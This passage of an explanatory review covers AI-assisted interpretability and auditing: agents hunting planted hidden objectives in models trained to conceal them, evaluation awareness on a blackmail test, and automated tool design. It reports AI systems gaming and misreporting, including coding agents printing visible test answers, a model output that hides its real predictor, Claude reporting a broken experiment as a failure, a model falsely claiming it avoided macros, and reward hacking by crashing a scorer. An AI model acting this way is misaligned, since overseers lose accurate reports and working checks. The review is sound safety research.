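| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not examine the target's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, agents did slightly worse with interpretability tools than without them.

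The most successful tool, text completion in batches, may have done best because of how some targets learned their behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on the other models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce some of their content when it continues raw text. The auditor succeeds largely by recovering the training data, as in the game of Marks and colleagues.

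The models that had learned from transcripts and had the stricter training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a language model all of a tool's output at once and asked it to guess the behaviour, or they asked another model that knew the behaviour to judge whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

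In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without batches, the agent never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. Writing the inputs in batches helped because the agent no longer made these decisions.

Other tools distracted the agent from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This made some behaviours easier to recognise and others harder. Agents with the summaries recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with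 60. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because it made targets confess to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

In other cases the agent had good evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. For the model that wrote code to satisfy the tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating. Agents also misread evidence from tools other than interpretability ones. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent reported it as flattery.

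A tool can still help an agent succeed by suggesting a specific question. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion in batches, neither of which used the model's internals.

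Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They used a small model as the auditor, so their results are better evidence of how much help such an agent needs than of the tools' limits. A stronger agent might have recognised what the programming features meant. The practical lesson for tool developers, though, is to test a tool with the kind of agent that will use it.

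### What a clean audit is worth

Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant an objective changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while a problem that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely. The auditor also knows that there is something to find. But the makers of these models trained them to hide their behaviour, and a model with a natural fault may not hide it. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, so the success rates can't be applied to ordinary models.

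Even if they could, a low success rate would make a clean result weak evidence. Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden objective is p before the audit, and the auditor finds such objectives with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If p is 10% and s is 15%, the result is 8.6%, so the audit has barely changed the estimate. The result would be 6.1% with the combined agents' 42% success rate, and 1.5% with the 86.6% that text completion achieved on its best group of models.

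Repeating the audit helps only if the failures are independent. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would find the objective at least once 96% of the time. But the *AuditBench* agent almost never discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through ordinary chat, even after many attempts. User sampling in batches revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with milder training against confessing, and in 14 of 16 on the other. Sixteen runs with a different tool can therefore be more useful than many repeats with the same one.

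Audits also need to be tested for false alarms, but every model in *AuditBench* has something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

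## AI agents that design interpretability tools

The agents in *AuditBench* used human-designed tools, some of which worked well on their own but did not help the agents. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear benefit, and they consider adapting such tools to agents an open problem. One approach is to let agents design the tools themselves.

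An agent uses a tool when it runs the tool unchanged, as the agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* did when they searched a finished sparse autoencoder. It tunes a tool when it adjusts settings or picks among options that people provided. It invents a tool when the method appears neither in its instructions nor in the literature. An invented tool should also pass a test that the agent could not see, because an agent that can see the test may build a tool that works only on that test.

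*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a test for agents that develop interpretability methods. One agent would develop methods on some tasks, and a second agent would use them on others. The second agent could solve these tasks without the methods, so the score would be how much faster it solves them with the methods. A method that fits only one task would score poorly.

### Prediction models for AI readers

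*Agentic-imodels*, by researchers at Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, presents regression models explicitly designed to be readable by AI. Regression models predict a number, such as the price of a house, from the columns of a table. AI agents that analyse data already use models like these, but the existing software is meant for people and often presents results as charts.

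The researchers gave a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a Python file containing a simple model. In each round the agent rewrote the model, ran two evaluations and recorded the scores. The researchers told it to build something new instead of adjusting a known model, and not to write the test answers into the model's description. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Repeating the Claude runs would take about three months of a $100-a-month subscription.

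The first evaluation measured accuracy on 65 datasets. The researchers ranked the evolved models and 16 existing ones by error on each dataset. Each model's score was its average rank divided by the number of models, so lower scores are better.

The second measured readability. In each test, the researchers fitted the model to data from an invented function, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise. GPT-4o then saw only the fitted model's printed description, for instance

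y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and had to answer a question about it. The prediction for x₀ = 2, with the other inputs at zero, is 2 × 2.98 + 0.01 = 5.97. Other questions asked which inputs matter, or what input would produce a given output. The coding agent could see 43 of these tests, and the researchers held back another 157. The table gives results on the held-back tests.

| Model | Accuracy rank (lower is better) | Tests passed |
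|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (existing) | 0.16 | 17% |
| Ordinary linear regression (existing) | 0.60–0.82 | 69% |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM (evolved) | 0.49 | 78% |
| SmartAdditive (evolved) | 0.62 | 73% |

The existing models are either accurate or readable, but not both. TabPFN, a neural network for tables, predicts very well, but its printed output contains almost nothing useful. Several evolved models seem to be both accurate and readable.

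Some of the other models did much worse on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. The researchers inspected these models and found that many printed the answers to the visible tests, despite the instructions. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, which overstates how well the scores agree across all models because the researchers had already removed those whose scores disagreed most.

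A further evaluation used 16 new datasets to test 103 models from one run. The evolved models still offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability. One passed 69% of the held-out tests, compared with 49% for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an established method with competitive accuracy.

The choice of AI reader made more difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the models much as GPT-4o had, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When the researchers reran the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the best evolved model passed 73% of the tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression, which had the same accuracy rank in that run.

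### A description that leaves out part of the model

HingeEBM shows how a model can score well on both evaluations even if its description is inaccurate. It first fits a line that can bend at two points for each input, and drops inputs that contribute little. If this leaves enough of the pattern unexplained, it fits an EBM to the remaining errors and adds the EBM's output to its prediction. The printed description omits the EBM and reduces each bent line to a single slope.

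The researchers fitted HingeEBM to data from y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂), where f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ above zero and 0.3x₂ below it. The model printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is the name of a simpler method. The equation works well when x₂ is positive. At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at zero, the true function gives −0.6 and the equation gives about −3.19. A reader who trusted the description would be wrong about the value and about the kind of model that produced it.

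Leaving the EBM out of the printed equation probably doesn't hurt HingeEBM's scores because the two evaluations use different data. Accuracy is measured on real datasets, where the hidden EBM can improve predictions, while readability is measured on invented functions. Many of these functions are straight lines that leave the EBM little to correct, so the printed equation is nearly right. The held-back tests would not expose the problem, since they are of the same kind as the visible ones.

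At least four of the ten models that the researchers highlight make predictions using a component that their printed descriptions leave out. Coding agents arrived at this design in separate runs, and the researchers describe it as optimising the display separately from the predictor. A simplified description can be useful, but anyone relying on it needs to know what it omits.

SmartAdditive is more transparent. It prints a slope for an input only when a straight line captures over 90% of the variation in that input's effect, and otherwise prints a table of values. On the same data, its table showed the change at x₂ = 0, although its printed output also labeled the model as ridge regression. Its accuracy rank of 0.62 is no better than that of the more readable existing models. HingeGAM, which has no separate hidden predictor, does better on both measures, so some of the improvement does not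 depend on a hidden predictor.

### Do the evolved models help other agents?

The researchers put ten evolved models into a software package and gave it to four data-analysis agents. The agents worked on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with the experts' and scored it from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
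|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Scores rose in 51 of the 52 pairings of agent and dataset. On data about mortgage lending, for example, HingeEBM's list of coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender, and the score of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The gains were not simply due to recommending a package, since the reported scores for Copilot and Codex changed by less than 4% when the researchers used the same wording to recommend either of two existing packages.

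Like the test in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, this experiment had separate agents use the tools on new tasks, but it measured the quality of their work rather than its speed. GPT-4o was the judge here and also the reader during most of the design runs, so it may favour the kind of output the evolved models produce. The agent that was already best gained the least, which suggests the benefit could shrink as agents improve.

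### How far this supports interpretability for AI readers

*Agentic-imodels* shows that a coding agent can optimise a description for an AI reader and that this can help other agents work. Applying the idea to large neural networks is much harder. A small regression model's formula often fits on a page, whereas a language model has billions of parameters. The coding agent could also replace one prediction model with a more readable one, but no readable substitute does the same job as Claude or Gemini. *Agentic-imodels* suggests extending the method to other tools, such as software that explains text or intervenes on a model, but does not do so itself.

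They did not test whether people can read the evolved models, and they say it is unclear how well their measure reflects readability for people. Most of the printed descriptions are short equations or tables. The coding agents often kept them short by imposing fixed limits, such as a maximum number of inputs, as researchers who build models for human readers have long done. Because the search mostly led to short, familiar descriptions, the experiment offers little support for the idea that AI readers benefit from descriptions people cannot understand.

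### A sparse autoencoder that Claude improved overnight

Sparse autoencoders are closer to the problem of interpreting large networks, but they are hard to improve because nobody knows which features a language model contains. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by using artificial activations generated from about 16,000 known features. Some of these features overlap or tend to occur together, as features in language models seem to.

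In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin (2026) describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the best existing autoencoder on this benchmark. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas in the task file.

The starting autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting the true features. Claude raised this to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. A simple classifier trained with the correct answers also scores 0.97. The average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Chanin estimates that an autoencoder of this size could reach about 0.87 at most.

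Two of the five changes behind this result were already options in Chanin's code, and Chanin had mentioned one of them in the task. Claude found two others in published papers without prompting. The more surprising of these was LISTA, an algorithm from 2010 that Chanin did not know. A normal sparse autoencoder decides in one step how much of each feature is present. Claude's version makes a first guess z₀, checks what the reconstruction gets wrong, and corrects the guess. In outline,

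z₁ = z₀ + 0.3 × E(h − Dz₀)

where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and E is the encoder's set of weights. The autoencoder then keeps only the largest values.

A small made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose h is (1, 0), which matches the first feature's direction exactly, and a second feature has the similar direction (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that measures overlap with each direction gives initial values of 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second. These values make the reconstruction too large, so the correction lowers them to about 0.81 and 0.56. The second feature, which should be absent, falls from 80% of the first feature's value to 69%.

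Claude's contribution lies between tuning and invention. Claude had the idea of combining LISTA with a modern sparse autoencoder, but a commenter on the post pointed out that interpretability researchers were already trying related older algorithms in 2024. Chanin also reported the result on the same artificial data that Claude had used to optimise the score, so there was no hidden test. Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its changes to that data and plans to build a more varied set.

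The gains have not clearly carried over to real language models. At the correction strength of 0.3, the LISTA version seems to break on them, and with weaker corrections Chanin could not distinguish an effect from noise. A proper test of a single change can cost over $1,000. Another commenter reported that a separate group of Claude agents reached 0.989 on the benchmark by dropping active features that did not improve the reconstruction, but had not tested this on a real model.

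Claude also needed supervision. In one round, a programming error kept its experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It repeated the experiment after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. It also tended to keep building on its first successes, and Chanin had to push it to try different ideas.

### A search through 2,500 probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and detects one property, such as whether a request is harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best.

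The search began with an attention probe, which gives each token a score and a weight and takes the weighted average. Averaging works badly when a short harmful request is hidden in a long prompt. If one token scores 10, the other 999 score 0 and all have equal weight, the average is 0.01. The attention probe's learned weights help, but it still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Its final probe had an error of 2.53% on separate test data, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. This error combines false alarms and missed attacks, and penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The new probe missed only 5% of the attacks in long prompts, but it missed 11% of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 2% for the attention probe.

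The gain held on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and on kinds of data that AlphaEvolve had not optimised for, which makes it the strongest result of its type. But AlphaEvolve's central idea was a version of MultiMax, which the researchers had already designed and which uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. The probe that the researchers designed and selected for further experiments had an error of 2.64%, and the difference between its error and that of AlphaEvolve's probe was not statistically significant.

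The search also took a lot of human work. Kramár and colleagues describe building an evaluation, running a small search, working out why separate measures lagged behind the optimised score, and repeating the process at a larger scale. Late in the search, the programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers think this happened because one of their prompts asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

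### Training a network to find circuits

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used AI for circuit discovery in a different way. Existing automated methods start a new search for each behaviour. Khadka instead trained a small neural network on 12 behaviours of GPT-2 small, so that it would learn a general strategy for removing connections that a behaviour does not need. Its reward favoured small circuits that stayed above a target for faithfulness:

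faithfulness = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL measures how far the circuit's next-word probabilities are from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same measure with every connection removed. A perfect match scores 1.

Khadka then applied the trained network, unchanged, to seven new behaviours. For choosing between "he" and "she", it found a circuit of 628 connections with a faithfulness of 0.997. Brief extra training reduced this to 390 connections with almost no loss. For a simple logical deduction, the extra training cut the circuit from 1,175 connections to 290 and raised its faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.92.

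The circuits from the unchanged network contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named as important. Some overlap is expected, because GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLPs, and a circuit with hundreds of connections will include many of them anyway. The stronger evidence is that random circuits of the same size had no faithfulness.

The trained network still did not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or the amount of computation used. Khadka designed the method, so the network learned a search strategy but did not invent a tool. The network finds circuits but does not explain what their components do.

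### Better scores without better understanding

An agent can only optimise something it can measure, and nobody can measure understanding directly, so designers use a proxy, such as the share of questions a reader answers correctly. The harder an agent optimises the proxy, the more likely it is to find ways to raise the score without improving understanding. This happened with HingeEBM's incomplete equation and with the models that recited test answers.

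Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because developers usually judge them partly by how well they reconstruct activations. *SynthSAEBench* tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that one type improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. Chanin found that using more than three rounds of correction in LISTA also improved reconstructions, but the features no longer matched the real ones. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an agent optimising reconstruction there could mistake such gains for progress.

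Random variation can also produce false gains, which grow with the number of attempts. Suppose 2,500 probes are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best-looking probe will then appear about one percentage point better than it is. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in their search came mostly from lucky starting values. They responded by training each design several times, and the separate test data kept such luck from inflating the final result.

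The same team saw a more obvious failure when they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing their probes. Their scoring counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve made some prompts long enough to crash the server. They corrected the scoring and advise others to expect similar surprises.

Coding agents in other fields also improve their scores on tests they can see without improving on hidden ones. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an early study of thousands of attempts by agents to improve code, scored on both kinds of test. The score improved only on the visible tests in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and in 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. These rates may not apply to interpretability, but it is harder to write hidden tests for whether an explanation is true than for whether a program runs fast.

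No interpretability method invented by an AI system appears to be in wide use. Nine searches for agents that improve interpretability tools, five in a preprint archive and four on the wider web, found no such method. The searches concentrated on sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit-finding methods. Only one looked for agents that improve activation verbalizers, and none covered news reports, so they could have missed a recent method or one that a company uses privately.

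## Reports from use in release audits and research

AI companies already use interpretability tools that people designed and AI systems run, and some have published their findings. Unlike the auditing games, these investigations had no known answers to check the findings against. These accounts can show that a tool led someone to a discovery they could then confirm in another way, but not how often the tool misleads people, because researchers rarely write up leads that went nowhere. If a tool suggests 100 explanations and five are right, readers may hear only about those five and be unable to distinguish it from a tool that made five suggestions, all of them right.

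### A stray language traced to faulty training data

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. One problem it investigated was that early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have triggered the switch, since the descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached it, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

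The researchers then took five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began to write in it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random. Because all five transcripts ended in a switch, however, the count can't show how often the descriptions name a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

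Because the model settled on a language so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected its training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to look for small signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind. This is good evidence for their explanation, although retraining the model without those examples would be a more direct test.

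The AI put the model's early guess about the user into words, and people noticed the pattern, thought of a cause and found the data. An engineer might have suspected faulty data just from the Russian answers to English prompts, so we cannot tell from this case how much time the autoencoder saved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a tool that answers questions would have been less useful here, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian. They also give more weight to an unprompted description, because a question about Russian could have led an activation oracle to guess.

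In another case, which the researchers call answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its written calculations kept producing 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers attached before they used the autoencoder to investigate. A tool contributes less when it supports an existing suspicion than when it suggests a new one, and people are at more risk of reading what they expect into its output.

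### A hidden calculation and a false flag

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result if the result was surprising. In one example, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

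The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The graph showed features for a number ending in 91 while the model was still reading the problem. These features influenced the final answer more than the tool's 492 did. The graph therefore supports the account of the calculation. It provides less evidence for the account of deception, which depends on how people interpret a few words in the descriptions.

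The Mythos Preview case raises the same difficulty. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script to say it had not. The descriptions portrayed the model as thinking about the task's grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it.

Anyone who read the script could have seen that the line was false. The descriptions added a motive, which is hard to confirm because it is not in the text. The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward it never mentioned makes this interpretation more plausible, but it involved a different model and task.

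### Measuring whether Claude suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests, because it may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually detect it when a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, but a model could suspect this without writing it down.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

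To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. It had to accept "this is a safety evaluation context", for example, but reject "careful evaluation of multiple sources". A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions passed. The table combines figures from Anthropic and from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

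| Source of the transcripts | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai, from users who had opted in to training | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never voiced any suspicion. Across 16 safety and ability evaluations, the share counted as aware was above 5% on ten, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The two Claude Code transcripts counted as aware turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

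Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked the measure in three situations where they could predict which way it should move:

- They compared test transcripts with ordinary use, which should make the model less suspicious.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. To find the direction, they compared its activations on a prompt saying that it was undergoing testing with those on a matched prompt.
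- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

Steering raised or lowered the measure as predicted on all six evaluations where the researchers tried both directions, including two on which the model voiced no suspicion. Rewriting the prompts lowered the measure, as predicted, or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

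These checks make it unlikely that the measure is meaningless, but each has a weakness. In the steering check, the researchers inserted a signal about testing and the verbalizer reported it. That ability is necessary, but it does not show that the verbalizer correctly reads a suspicion that arises naturally. Rewriting a prompt changes its format as well as its realism. The phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but a model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without forming any view about whether it is being tested. A verbalizer that only named formats would also score higher on tests than on ordinary use, and lower after the rewriting.

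### Why 26% is not a probability

The 26% for SWE-bench Verified does not mean that Claude was 26% sure it was in a test, or that it knew in 26% of cases and had no idea in the rest. The figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose each description has the same chance q of mentioning a test, independently of the others. With n tokens per transcript,

share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

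A share of 26% with 50 tokens implies that q is about 0.6%, which would give a share of 6% with 10 tokens and 70% with 200. These numbers are only illustrative because real descriptions of one transcript are not independent, but the choice of 50 clearly matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it arbitrary and recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

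The formula also shows why the grader has to be very accurate. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand, but if it wrongly accepted 3% of descriptions, it would count 78% of transcripts as aware even if none of them were. It counted under 1% of transcripts from ordinary use as aware, so it must wrongly accept far fewer than 3% of descriptions from everyday conversations. False alarms could still be more common on technical tasks, where words such as "evaluation" and "test" have many other uses.

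On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which Opus 4.6 openly voiced suspicion. This was the only evaluation where the model did so more than 5% of the time. Its responses were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them. If a model voices suspicion in 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 30 about 60% of the time.

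Sampling is only part of the explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. The verbalizer can evidently miss a thought even as the model writes it down. Comparisons between evaluations are also limited, because a suspicion that lasts throughout a response is much easier to detect than an equally strong one that appears only briefly.

An easier approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they point out that the model could notice clues on rereading that it had missed the first time, and that a deceptive model could lie. They also acknowledge that simple classifiers might detect test awareness without a verbalizer.

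AI systems did most of the routine work in this study, including describing the activations, grading the descriptions and rewriting the prompts. Fifty transcripts produce 2,500 descriptions, which would take a person days to read carefully. People chose the comparisons, decided what counted as awareness and checked a sample of the grades. Anthropic treats the output as a source of leads, which its researchers try to confirm with other methods.

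### Cammarata's claim about neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, and worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Like most of the field, he had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, an idea known as superposition. In the essay, he argues that he and others misread the evidence.

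Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that models pack features into neurons arbitrarily. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped forms. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

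He explains many of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned one thing extends to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

The longest published extracts are in *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter post by thezvi. In one, Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses turned out to contain words with "pr". An AI assistant is well suited to this work because it can decode an address or translate Bengali in seconds, whereas a person may not realise there is anything to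 decode.

Cammarata made the best-known reinterpretation without help from AI. He writes that he opened a set of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what they had in common, and saw the V-shape almost at once. The Hindustan Times reports that he worked with modern AI tools on the audit of GPT-2 XL. It does not say which judgements were his and which came from the tools, so we can't tell from the result whether an AI system working alone would have reached the same conclusions.

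### Comparing 70% with 1.7%

The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and that he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. These figures do not show that the share of neurons people understand has risen fortyfold.

The earlier work scored GPT-4's explanations of the neurons. A low score might mean that a neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 explained it badly, so a neuron with one main meaning could still be missing from the 1.7%. The new figure is a judgement about the neurons themselves.

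The standard behind the 1.7% is also unclear. That percentage corresponds to about 5,200 neurons, several times the roughly 1,000 for which OpenAI reported explanations scoring at least 0.8, so it must come from a different and probably more lenient threshold.

With 500 random neurons, a share of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The result depends much more on what counts as one main meaning, because a reader looking for a common theme can often find one. "Pointed things" is a good description of the cat and car neuron because it also predicts that the neuron will respond to a fox and ignore a snail's shell. A looser theme might fit the examples that suggested it without predicting how the neuron responds to new ones.

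To test for this, researchers could mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and give them to the same reader without revealing which sets were mixtures. If the reader found one main meaning in many of the mixtures, the 70% would be too high. OpenAI also released its explanations and scores for every neuron in the model, so researchers could compare 2023 and 2026 fairly by scoring the old and new explanations of the same 500 neurons with the same method.

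The essay gives a higher figure for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole appears to be one side of a neuron's activity, either positive or negative. Counting poles gives a higher share than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons will have one main job on each side, and those two jobs may differ. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not a like-for-like comparison.

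### Completeness and the missing technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the findings "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning.

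His other objection would apply even if the labels were right. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL is a small model by current standards, yet its neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a mechanism may involve many more than two neurons. Nobody could check every combination, so researchers still could not show that a model contains nothing dangerous.

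Cammarata thinks completeness will become easier as the work progresses. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the possibilities for those around it. If one neuron feeds into another that researchers already understand, a proposed label for the first has to make sense of that connection. On this view, explaining a whole network may be easier than finding a vague concept such as deception among many unexplained neurons. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the early answers being right, because a wrong answer that fits its neighbours can mislead a crossword solver for a long time.

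Some independent evidence supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If so, researchers may not always need to train a sparse autoencoder first. But sparsity means that a computation involves few units, and each of those neurons could still have several meanings, so the paper does not confirm Cammarata's percentages. It also came before the essay and was not a test of it.

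Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article published two days after the essay, notes that he separates his observations from his proposed explanations and his more speculative hopes. It adds that a technical paper will describe the language model experiments in detail. Neither that paper nor an independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The claim that the results also hold for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, rests on the same paper.

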